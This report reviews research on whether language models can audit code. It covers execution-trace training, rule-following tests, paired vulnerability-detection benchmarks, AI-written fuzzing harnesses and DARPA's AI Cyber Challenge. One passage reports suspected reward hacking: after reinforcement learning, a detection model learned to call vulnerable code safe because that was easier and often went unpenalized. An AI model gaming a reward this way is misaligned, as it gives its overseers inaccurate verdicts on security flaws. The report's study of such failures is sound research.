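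Rahmani attributes the failures to CWM reading tokens rather than individual characters. The same characters can form different tokens depending on what surrounds them. The separator "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but that token doesn't appear in "a-.-.b" because the tokenizer splits the text elsewhere. A model that has to split the string at "-." may therefore not recognise the separator. This explanation is plausible and fits the failures, but the string functions may also have been harder in other ways. Testing a model that reads single characters would help settle the question.

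Rahmani also rewrote some of the programs that CWM had failed on, splitting complicated lines into simpler ones without changing the result. This raised the CruxEval score from 85.0% to 90.4%, which supports the idea that complicated lines cause some of the errors. The gain is somewhat overstated, though, because Rahmani rewrote only programs CWM had failed on, so no correct answer could become wrong.

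On long runs, CWM fails in a different way, usually by losing its place in the program rather than losing track of the variables. Rahmani tested it on programs that only shuffle the values of five variables, up to 128 times. Its accuracy collapsed after 64 shuffles, usually because it wrote down the wrong next line, even though it had been given the program, and every later state was then wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and left CWM to predict only the values, it was still 90% accurate after 128 shuffles.

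CWM also failed to finish 0.8% of the CruxEval traces and 4.1% of the HumanEval traces within the 8,000-token limit, even though these are short functions on small inputs.

### Skipping ahead with a neural debugger

Human programmers usually use a debugger rather than follow a program line by line. A debugger runs the program up to a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and then shows the values of the variables. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) trained models to imitate a debugger.

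The traces recorded for CWM were each arranged as a tree, with the steps inside a function call beneath the line that made the call. A program moved through the tree using randomly chosen debugger commands, such as stepping into a function, stepping over it or running to a breakpoint, and the model learned to predict the state after each command. For the leap-year function, a breakpoint on the last line would let the model go straight to predicting "year = 1900, remainder = 0". This saves almost nothing in a three-line function, but it could save thousands of rows in a loop with a thousand passes.

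Beck and colleagues fine-tuned CWM in this way. On CruxEval, the new model predicted the output in a single jump with 77.9% accuracy, up from 58.1% for the original CWM. Accuracy reached 83.2% when the command included the text of the line to stop at, still below the 87.7% that CWM achieves with a full trace. Accuracy fell as the model skipped more of the run, and it fell more steeply for a small model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model has to work out the steps it skips without writing anything down, which is the difficulty that Nye and colleagues had tried to avoid.

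The models can also work backwards from a result to an input that would produce it. The fine-tuned CWM found a valid input for 66.5% of the CruxEval functions. Similarly, auditors often want to know what input would lead to a particular bad state. Many inputs may give the same result, just as many pairs of numbers have the same sum, so the model has to propose one. A conventional debugger can step backwards only through a run that has already happened.

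The neural debuggers predicted the next line reliably, and most of their mistakes were in the values of variables. Rahmani found the opposite in long runs, probably because a single wrong line in a run of 128 steps ruins everything after it, whereas Beck and colleagues scored one command at a time. The lines in Rahmani's shuffling programs also look nearly the same, so it is easy to copy the wrong one.

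### Following written rules

All of this training used real programming languages, mostly Python, so accurate predictions might reflect familiarity with how such languages usually behave. A stricter test is to give a model the written rules of a language and see whether it follows them. Thimmaiah and colleagues found that models often did not follow altered rules, but their tasks could involve long calculations, which may have caused some of the failures.

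*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that required a much shorter answer. Models were given a program in a small C-like language, along with the language's grammar and formal rules. They had to say whether the program would finish normally or stop with an error, and name the rule behind any error. The researchers took 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each. The faults were dividing by zero, computing a remainder with a zero divisor, using an undeclared variable, and placing either of the loop commands "break" and "continue" outside a loop.

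The best model overall was DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, a reasoning model. The table shows its accuracy under the usual rules, rules that swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, and rules that used unfamiliar symbols. Each cell gives two scores, one for each notation used to write the rules.

| Programs | Usual rules | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people (median 19 lines) | 99%, 98% | 77%, 71% | 98%, 88% |
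| Machine-generated (median 786 lines) | 89%, 90% | 58%, 57% | 68%, 57% |

The near-perfect scores under the usual rules are weak evidence of rule-following. All five faults are also errors in C, so a model could recognise them from its training and use the written rules only to look up a number. The unfamiliar symbols are a better test because they have no usual meaning the model could use instead of the rules. A score of 98% on short programs suggests that this model can apply rules it has just read.

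Exchanged meanings did more harm, and the 77% figure may overstate success at following them. The exchange swapped the signs for multiplication and division but left the remainder sign and the loop commands alone, so only one of the five faults, division by zero, depends directly on a swapped symbol. A model that ignored the exchange would miss that fault but could still recognise the other four, which would lower its accuracy by about 17 percentage points. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 22 and 27 points, so it may have made little use of the new meanings. Marinov and colleagues did find that accuracy on division by zero fell under the exchanged rules.

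The strongest model followed unfamiliar rules on short programs but reverted to a familiar symbol's usual meaning when the rules gave it a different one. Weaker models relied more on familiar symbols. Across all the models, the median drop on short programs was 19 points when symbols exchanged meanings and 32 points when the symbols were unfamiliar. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems.

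Sometimes a model reached the right verdict but cited the wrong rule. One five-line program had a "continue" outside any loop. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B correctly called the program invalid but cited the rule about "break". In another program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but gave the number of the next rule on the list, an unrelated one. This second mistake looks clerical, since the model had understood the fault. The first is more worrying because the model cited a rule that describes a different fault.

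Marinov and colleagues counted both as wrong, but such cases explain only a small part of the failures on short programs. The three best models each cited the wrong rule 63 to 169 times in 5,832 attempts, and passed a faulty program as valid 509 to 779 times. Wrong citations were much more common on the machine-generated programs, with 597 to 1,003 per model.

### Predicting a run or running the program

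If the code will run, running it is usually better than having a model predict what it will do. The result is exact for that input and environment, and a short function finishes long before a large model could write 497 tokens about it.

But some code won't run, and some takes hours to run. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual obstacles to running code, including missing dependencies, incomplete programs, and the work of setting up a safe, isolated environment. The paper also measures how much is lost by predicting what code will do instead of running it.

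CWM was trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for correctly predicting a program's output. It was also trained to write solutions to contest problems, predict what they would print on the sample tests, and revise them if the prediction didn't match the expected answer. On one set of problems, a version of CWM trained only to write solutions solved 60.8% without this feedback. The new model solved 63.2% using its own predictions as feedback and 65.3% using the results of running the code. On a second set, the figures were 61.0%, 62.3% and 63.8%.

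Predicted runs therefore gave about half the improvement of real runs, although some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the feedback. The training was necessary in any case. When Maimon and colleagues tried the same procedure with Qwen3-32B, which had not received this training, its solve rate was 10.6 percentage points lower on the first set of problems and 20.1 points lower on the second.

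The contest problems gave this model the expected answers, which an auditor often lacks. The programs were also single files. Maimon and colleagues say the main weakness of simulation is heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers.

Small error rates compound over long runs. If a model predicted each step with 99% accuracy and its mistakes were independent, it would get through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, and it would almost never get through 1,000.

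A program's behaviour may also depend on things outside its text, such as the contents of a file, a reply from another computer or the time of day. CWM's traces leave out global variables (those shared across a whole program) and effects on the outside world, so its training offers little help with these. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a newer collection, extends tracing to 14 programming languages and contains 1.3 million programs with their traces. It describes running each file three times under identical settings to exclude programs whose behaviour varies from run to run. This makes the training data cleaner but also removes many programs whose outcome depends on timing, and faults in concurrent code often depend on timing. Running such a program once isn't enough to predict what it will do, because the next run may differ.

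## Does training on execution or on known bugs produce a better auditor?

In Meta's experiments for Code World Model, training on execution traces made models much better at predicting outputs but no better at repairing real software. Other researchers have studied more directly whether such training helps models find faults, and many more have trained models on known vulnerabilities.

### From prediction to debugging

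An early attempt, *SemCoder* (2024), trained DeepSeekCoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic Python programs and explanations of how they run. Another model wrote the explanations, some working from an input to its output and others from an output to a possible input. The researchers ran the code and discarded explanations that ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy at predicting outputs on CruxEval rose from 41.2% to 65.1%.

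The model learned more from explanations in words than from literal traces. In a separate comparison on the same programs, training on explanations gave 63.5% accuracy and the best of three trace formats gave 55.6%, even though the traces were always accurate and the explanations sometimes contained faulty steps.

In the debugging test, each model wrote a program, ran it against tests, explained in words why it had failed and revised it, for up to five rounds. The table shows how many HumanEval problems the models eventually solved, before and after further training on debugging examples.

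| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SemCoder | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| SemCoder-S, with extra instruction data | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder-Instruct | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 77.4% | 83.5% |

The model that had only the programs and explanations did no better than the ordinary instruction-tuned version of DeepSeekCoder. SemCoder-S did better, but it had also trained on general instructions and contest problems, so its better result can't be attributed entirely to execution training. Its lead over the two rivals shrank from 7.4 points to 1.9 once every model had been trained on debugging. The tests also revealed to the models that something was wrong, which an auditor has to discover.

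*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) reports on a simpler method, showing a model real traces while it repairs its code, without any special training. The traces made the model much less likely to resubmit the same program, and on one benchmark they led to repairs that fresh attempts did not find. They didn't help on competitive-programming problems, where the model had more often misunderstood the task. A trace shows what the program did, which doesn't tell the model how to correct its misunderstanding.

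### Training on traces of bugs

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest public test of whether records of behaviour help a model find faults. Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown and works out which conditions lead down each path through the code. For the faulty leap-year function, it would record that the result is true for every year divisible by 4, rather than recording a single run for 1900.

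The researchers ran a symbolic execution tool called Soteria on about a million open-source C files and obtained about 34,000 usable traces. In 3,208 of them, Soteria had proved that a bug occurs on every feasible input. The researchers continued training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on different selections of these traces. They then asked it whether each of 500 other C programs, with comments removed, had a stated property, such as always stopping or never misusing memory. Half of the programs violated the property.

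| Extra training | Reasons before answering? | Violations caught | Sound programs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 49.4% | 90.7% |
| The 3,208 C files without traces | No | 40.2% | 87.4% |
| All traces | No | 39.9% | 83.8% |
| Bug traces only | No | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| None | Yes | 48.0% | 85.4% |
| Bug traces only | Yes | 67.3% | 78.0% |

Training on the bug traces helped and training on the same files without traces did not, so seeing more C code can't explain the improvement. But when the trained model answered without reasoning, it caught more violations and also reported violations in more programs that had none, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. Every trace it was trained on contained a bug, so it may simply have become more likely to report one.

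The result with reasoning is more convincing. Bayer and colleagues counted unfinished answers as wrong, and the trained model failed to finish 13.4% of the tasks. Among the tasks it finished, it caught 77.1% of violations and cleared 90.8% of sound programs, compared with 50.8% and 91.2% for the original model answering without reasoning. If the trained model had only become more willing to report bugs, the share of sound programs it cleared would have fallen much more. The unfinished tasks may have been harder, however, which would inflate the trained model's scores. With reasoning switched on for both models, training also raised detection of data races, where parts of a program interfere with each other's data, from 45% to 69%. Soteria does not check for data races, so the model had apparently learned something more general than the kinds of bugs Soteria detects.

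The "all traces" row is awkward for literal-behaviour auditing because most of those traces were not proven bugs, and training on them made the model worse at finding violations. But that set was also larger and included incomplete analyses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using neutral records instead of records of bugs. The gain from bug traces also depended on their format. When the researchers converted them from Soteria's web-page format to plain text, the reasoning model caught only 33.2% of violations and gave no usable verdict on 45% of the tasks. They did not test whether any of the gains carry over to auditing real projects.

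### The paired test

Most specialised detectors learn from labelled examples of vulnerable and safe code. Researchers usually take the labels from a project's history, treating a function as vulnerable before a security fix and safe afterwards. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 227 studies and found that differing datasets, splits and metrics made the detectors hard to compare. A detector can also score well by recognising the kinds of code that often have vulnerabilities, such as code that unpacks files, rather than the vulnerabilities themselves.

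A paired test makes that shortcut much less useful. The model receives a vulnerable function and, separately, its repaired version, and must flag the first and clear the second. The two usually have the same purpose and nearly the same names, and may differ by a single input-length check. A model that recognises only the general look of the code will give both the same verdict.

PrimeVul, a 2024 benchmark, popularized this test and removed duplicated examples and doubtful labels that had inflated earlier results. According to *Security Is Relative* (2026), some detectors fell from an F1 score above 0.60 to below 0.05. GPT-4 got 12.9% of PrimeVul's pairs right when it reasoned first, and fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters got 1.6% to 3.0% right.

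Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, give those paired figures, add newer ones, and show how to correct for guessing. A model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p) and exactly backwards with the same probability. A coin flip, for example, gets 25% of pairs right and 25% reversed. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives zero for any such guesser.

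Here are their results for four models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions.

| Model | Right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Right minus reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |

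GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score of the four and got the fewest pairs right. Flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.67, so its score is almost no evidence of whether it could recognize the repairs. Claude Opus 4.8 was usually right when it gave the two functions in a pair different verdicts, but it gave them the same verdict in about 80% of pairs. Of the 68 models tested, 37 had a corrected score statistically indistinguishable from zero.

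These results probably understate what the models could do with a whole project, because some faults depend on how other code calls the function. Nobody measured how well people do on these pairs. But missing context doesn't fully explain the results. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the open models' internal activations, and on pairs of nearly equal length it typically ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one 78% of the time. For the six models where they compared the two methods, rankings based on the models' own verdicts were right only 50% to 57% of the time.

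So the models' activations contained a usable signal that their verdicts did not reflect, but that signal may not mean the models understood the fault. It followed code that repairs tend to add, and where a repair had removed code, the classifier was right only about 55% of the time.

### What models learn from labelled vulnerabilities

Fine-tuning on labels often teaches the shortcut that a paired test exposes. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* Without reasoning, the models wrongly flagged 22% to 30% of the unrelated safe functions but about 95% of repaired functions.

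The second figure may be somewhat inflated. Both test sets drew their vulnerable functions from the same pool, yet Qwen3-8B caught 97% of them in one set and 84% in the other, so the sets must have contained different functions. The models may therefore have trained on the vulnerable versions of some functions and later been tested on the repaired versions.

Training on the pairs themselves did not solve the problem. Qwen3-8B then reached 57.5% accuracy, about what it would have scored by calling everything vulnerable. Huang and colleagues also trained the models to explain their verdicts, using explanations written by a stronger model that was given the correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained on unrelated safe functions, this cut false alarms on repaired code from 94.4% to 64.6%, mostly because the model flagged less code overall. Its recall also fell, from 97.0% to 69.4%.

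In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found that detectors can use function length as a shortcut. In PrimeVul's training data, 0.27% of the shortest functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest, so a detector can perform well by treating length as a warning sign. But repairs usually add code, which can make the repaired version look more vulnerable. CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model, gave the vulnerable version the higher vulnerability score in only 25.8% of the pairs where the repair had lengthened the function by more than 15%. Adding comments that contained no words to one vulnerable function also raised its score.

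Bian and colleagues then trained a detector to compare the two versions as if they had the same length, and averaged its scores over several fixed lengths. It ranked 59.4% of PrimeVul pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking is easier than giving the right verdict on both functions, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table above.

Adding more context did not make fine-tuning work either. For *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) built 417 pairs from the Linux kernel, including related functions and definitions where a flaw depended on them. They fine-tuned three models on five datasets each and held out vulnerabilities from 2025 to test for memorisation. The best detection score was 52.1%, about two points above chance. They concluded that fine-tuning had changed the models' threshold for reporting a flaw without improving their reasoning.

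### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

The most favourable results come from models that learn to reason about a flaw before giving a verdict. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The labels came from existing datasets, including one that pairs each vulnerability with an input that crashes the program. Each larger model analysed every example eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest analysis that reached the correct verdict. When all attempts failed, they added written advice about that type of flaw and tried again.

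VulnLLM-R achieved a higher F1 score than both of its teacher models, and than OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also did well on flaw types and a language, Java, that were absent from its training. A version trained on verdicts alone did worse, especially on the unfamiliar flaw types. This is good evidence that learning to reason helps, but weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound, because the researchers selected analyses by whether their verdicts were correct, and a wrong argument can reach the right verdict.

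Nie and colleagues also gave the model tools for looking up related code and tested the resulting agent on five software projects absent from its training. It found about as many vulnerabilities as agents using o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with fewer false positives. The test counted a vulnerability as found if the agent flagged any function that the repair changed, which favours agents that flag a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions examined in one project. More impressively, VulnLLM-R's agent found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of popular software. The comparison on the five projects did not include the model without its special training, so it doesn't measure how much that training contributed.

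VulnLLM-R got only 7% right on Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, partly because it often answered in a different format from the one requested. When another model read its verdicts, it got 12% right.

After the first round of training, Nie and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts instead of giving it answers to imitate. They gave the highest reward for recognising a vulnerability and naming its type, and less for recognising it but naming the wrong type. The model became worse, missing far more vulnerabilities because it called code safe more often. The researchers suspect reward hacking, since calling code safe was easier than identifying the exact flaw and often brought no penalty.

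*VULPO* (2025) describes a more detailed reward. A second model judges whether the detector gave the right verdict, located the vulnerability and explained its cause and consequences. It checks the answer against a list drawn from the published description of the vulnerability, the developer's note on the repair and the code. For a repaired function, the detector has to explain why the repair works. This comes closer to rewarding an accurate account of what the code does, provided the judge can tell whether an account is accurate.

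*From SFT to RL* (2026) likewise argues that a simple right-or-wrong reward misses the quality of the reasoning. In figures collected by Cichoń and Dmitruk, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 21.1% on pairs after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B, an untuned model of the same size, scored 7.5%, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 22.5%. The test also required a judge to accept the model's explanation. This is the best evidence from paired tests that special training can help a small model, though the trained model only about matched a strong general one.

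### Special training or general ability?

Better general training may explain more of the progress than training specifically on bugs. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, the raw version of Qwen3-8B had a corrected paired score of −2 points, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 12. Seven models trained specifically for security scored between −3 and 4. The raw model may have scored low partly because it struggled with the format of the task, but this is a weaker explanation for the security-trained models' scores.

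Results on Bayer and colleagues' programs suggest the same thing. Without their training and without reasoning first, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 92.0% of the violations and cleared 98.3% of the sound programs. Their best version of Qwen3-8B caught 67.3% and cleared 78.0%. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Mistral models caught only 41% to 51% of violations, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 675 billion.

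This comparison cannot show which kind of training produces a better auditor, because commercial developers do not publish their full training data. Claude Opus 4.7 may have learned from execution traces, vulnerability reports or both. "Untuned" means only that Bayer and colleagues added no training of their own.

No public experiment has isolated training on literal behaviour as the cause of better audits. Bayer and colleagues came closest, but their successful training set contained only bugs, and their tests used short single-file programs with the property to check already stated. According to Thimmaiah and colleagues, much of this research rests on an "implicit hypothesis" that models learn the meaning of programs from execution data.

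The highest paired score that Cichoń and Dmitruk found came from a system with no special training. *Security Is Relative* describes several agents that write a contract stating how the code should behave, then check the code against it. The agents got 64% of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs right, while the best untuned result without such a contract was about 22% on any of the published sets of pairs. Some of the difference may come from dividing the work among several agents rather than from the contract. Still, the result suggests that some failures on paired tests come from not knowing what the code was supposed to do, which better prediction of its behaviour would not fix.

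## What do AI fuzzing and bug-finding competitions show?

Some failures on paired tests happened because the auditor didn't know what the code was supposed to do. Fuzzing avoids this problem for the many bugs that make a program crash or misuse its memory. An auditor can tell that this behaviour is wrong without knowing the author's purpose, and can confirm each finding by rerunning the program. Fuzzing projects and bug-finding competitions therefore provide some of the strongest evidence about AI auditors, although they test an easier kind of judgement than many audits need.

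### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzer that generates inputs purely at random rarely gets far into a program. *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, a talk by Google engineer Smith (2023), uses a toy program that reads two numbers and crashes only if the first is 42 and the second is 43. If both numbers lie between 0 and 255, a random pair has a 1 in 65,536 chance of crashing it.

Coverage-guided fuzzers do better by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. An input that starts with 42 passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and tries small variations on it. If it changes one number at a time, it needs about 256 tries on average to find the 42 and about 256 more to find the 43, without any information about what the numbers mean.

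A library is a collection of functions for other programs to use, so it can't run on its own. To fuzz it, somebody has to write a harness that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into data the library expects, calls its functions in a sensible order and cleans up afterwards. A harness for the leap-year function would turn the bytes into a year and pass it to the function.

The verdict usually comes from a sanitizer, which is checking code that developers add when they build the program. Suppose a program written in C reserves space for ten numbers and then reads an eleventh. C does not check for this, so the program may continue with whatever value is next in memory. A sanitizer stops the program at the bad read and reports where it happened.

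A sanitizer is an unusually good oracle because no author wants a program to read memory it never reserved. It detects such reads without relying on names, comments or a specification. But it doesn't detect other kinds of fault, such as the leap-year function's wrong result for 1900.

### OSS-Fuzz and the language model's jobs

Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source software continuously since 2016. Writing harnesses for it takes skill, and Google divides the job into five steps: drafting a harness, fixing build errors, fixing obvious mistakes when it runs, running it for longer and finding the cause of any crashes, and repairing the vulnerabilities. A language model handled the first two steps in August 2023 and could do the first four by November 2024.

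Google's AI-written fuzzing harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. Google believed that the flaw was about twenty years old and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. According to SC Media, most of the 26 were out-of-bounds reads, the same kind of error as reading the eleventh number in a list of ten.

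The new harnesses reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects, but a harness can reach a line without testing it thoroughly. In the cJSON library, an AI-written harness found a vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness already tested. The same lines can behave differently under different settings, so a new harness may expose a fault in code that a fuzzer has run many times.

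In this work the model's harnesses determined what code ran, and the fuzzer and sanitizer found the fault. The model could misunderstand much of the library and still contribute to a real finding, so the 26 vulnerabilities are good evidence that models write useful harnesses but only indirect evidence that they can work out what code does.

By July 2026, Google had started automating the fifth step. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, report that OSS-Fuzz now passes crash details to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent that looks for the cause and writes a patch. The service covers memory-safety flaws in C and C++ programs, and Google engineers review each patch while it remains in beta. Kilian and Ingram say that OSS-Fuzz has found tens of thousands of bugs with a false positive rate close to zero, and that the rate is often high for agents that scan code without fuzzing.

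Language models have also begun to write proofs, which cover the inputs that a fuzzer never tries. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reported that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz and that the proofs covered their compiled code, the form a computer runs. Somebody still has to state the property to be proved, which is much easier for memory safety than for whatever else a library is meant to do.

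### When the harness causes the crash

A real crash can still be a false positive if the harness uses a library in a way its documentation doesn't support. For example, the documentation might tell programmers to open a document before asking for its first page. A harness that doesn't open the document first may crash inside the library, and the sanitizer's report will look just like the report of a genuine fault.

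So fuzzing needs a specification, at least of how other programs may use the library. Automated tools have often got these rules wrong. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from earlier work. About 51% of the crashes found by Hopper were spurious. CKGFuzzer, which uses a language model, produced 199 crashes, 84.4% of which came from misusing the library. NEXZZER filtered out 94% of its crashes as misuse.

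For the tool PromeFuzz, a filter built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sorted the crashes after fuzzing and raised the share of genuine faults from 2.7% to 89.7%. Sheng and colleagues wanted to prevent false crashes before fuzzing began, so they set out four principles for a correct harness.

| Principle | What it requires of the harness |
|---|---|
| Logic correctness | It has no bugs of its own, such as data left over from the previous input |
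| API protocol compliance | It calls the library's functions in a permitted order and with valid data |
| Security boundary respect | It uses the library's public functions and does not bypass their safety checks |
| Entry point adequacy | It starts from functions that lead to the code of interest and to risky memory operations |

They also defined each principle mathematically. For logic correctness, suppose someone records the library calls that the harness makes on each input, then repeats each set of calls in a fresh process with the same data. If none of these repeats crashes, the harness must not crash when it handles all the inputs one after another. If it does, something must have carried over from one input to the next, and the definition counts this as a fault in the harness.

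No program can check these definitions exactly from source code, so the researchers built QuartetFuzz, which checks them approximately. One AI agent works out the library's rules from its documentation, source code and existing uses, citing a file and line for each rule. Another agent writes the harness, then runs it on inputs designed to expose its mistakes, checking whether it reaches the intended function and whether it crashes.

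Sheng and colleagues first tried the checks on 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already using for 70 projects. They found 53 violations of the first two principles. Maintainers had confirmed 45 of these and fixed 35. Fourteen of the 53 had been producing false crashes, which shows that years of use had not removed the problem. This doesn't refute Google's claim of a near-zero false positive rate, because these figures count faulty harnesses rather than false reports.

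Faulty harnesses can hide real bugs as well as produce false reports. One OpenSSL harness called the library's functions in the wrong order. Once the researchers corrected it, the fuzzer found a memory error that had been in the code for more than 25 years. A missing call in another harness had hidden a memory leak in the tidy-html5 library.

In a separate test, QuartetFuzz wrote harnesses for 100 functions that already had good human-written ones. It produced a working harness for 96 of them, compared with 74 for PromeFuzz and 64 for Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen. All three used the same language model. On average, QuartetFuzz's harnesses reached 17.7% of the lines of code, the same as the human ones. Removing the agent's report on the library's rules cut the number of working harnesses to 83, the largest loss from removing any single component. So knowing how the library was meant to be used helped,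 even though the fuzzer's oracle does not depend on the code's purpose.

The researchers then ran the system on 23 projects, where it produced 81 crashes. It attributed 44 of these to the harness and 37 to the library. Without that sorting, more than half of the reports would have been false. The researchers found five more bugs by giving some harnesses better starting inputs, which brought the total to 42 reports. Developers fixed or confirmed 29, rejected 2 and had not yet judged the other 11. The published false positive rate of 4.8% is the 2 rejections divided by all 42 reports. Counting only the 31 reports that developers had judged, the rate was 6.5%.

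Other projects have also had good results with reports that include a working crash. For instance, *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) found no false positives in 372 AI-written reports about the program radare2.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest competition for autonomous auditors was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final using the teams' code, the organisers' records and discussions with both.

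Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models over about 143 hours. The scored part had 48 challenges, made from 24 C or Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. Most of the vulnerabilities were newly written but modelled on old ones, so that models could not simply recall them from training. Systems had to search a whole project in 16 challenges and were given a recent code change to examine in the other 32.

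A system proved that it had found a vulnerability by supplying an input that triggered abnormal behaviour such as a crash, which earned up to 2 points. A patch earned up to 6 points if it stopped every known input from triggering the flaw, including inputs from rival teams and the organisers. Systems could also judge warnings from static analysers (tools that flag suspicious code without running it) for up to 1 point each. Correctly linking a crash, its patch and any related warning earned up to 7 more points, but a wrong link lost points. The rewards for proofs, patches and warning judgements shrank over time, to half their value at the deadline.

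The organisers also multiplied each challenge score by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of accurate submissions. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost about 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. A maintainer who received one bad report for every good one would probably be less forgiving.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). (DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, so some accounts give lower percentages.) In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%.

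Better models may explain part of that improvement, but the competition had also changed. In the semifinal, a team could get credit for a patch only if it had first triggered the flaw itself, which hurt systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. The final removed this requirement, used different flaws, adopted OSS-Fuzz as its standard setup, and gave teams their own budgets and three unscored practice rounds.

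The teams also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, along with 11 patches, at the time, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and 12. All were genuine failures, but most of those in Java projects were not what people usually think of as vulnerabilities, because the program had run out of memory or stack space (the area that tracks function calls).

The advertised cost of about $152 per competition task is not the price of finding a new vulnerability. The spending that Zhang and colleagues list for the seven teams adds up to about $355,500. At $152 each, that would pay for more than 2,300 tasks, so a task cannot mean a distinct flaw. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws that the teams found gives roughly $6,600 per flaw. A single auditor would pay less, because the total includes patching and seven teams searching for the same flaws.

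### What separated the teams

Keeping a system running mattered more than clever bug-finding. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but then largely stopped scoring, probably because a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space for its compiled files. Another team's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered.

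Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because of accuracy penalties. Theori had more points before penalties but lost 16.3 for inaccurate submissions, many of which it made in bursts on a few challenges. Only 31.7% of its patches counted as accurate, though some of the others may have repaired the code, because the rules also counted redundant patches as inaccurate.

The final ranking is therefore a poor guide to which method reads code best. One missed setting could hurt a team's result more than a weak model could. Some systems discarded correct findings because they ran each triggering input only once. For example, a planted flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, crashed the program on the second run. The organisers' check repeated each input 100 times.

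### How much was the language model's work?

Every finalist used both language models and conventional fuzzing, but in very different proportions. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and traditional program analysis, and used language models for supporting tasks such as generating starting inputs. It earned 70.1 points for triggering vulnerabilities, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6. FuzzingBrain ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel but otherwise depended on language models, and it earned 52.3. These scores suggest that language models did not do most of the finding, although stability and speed also affected the totals.

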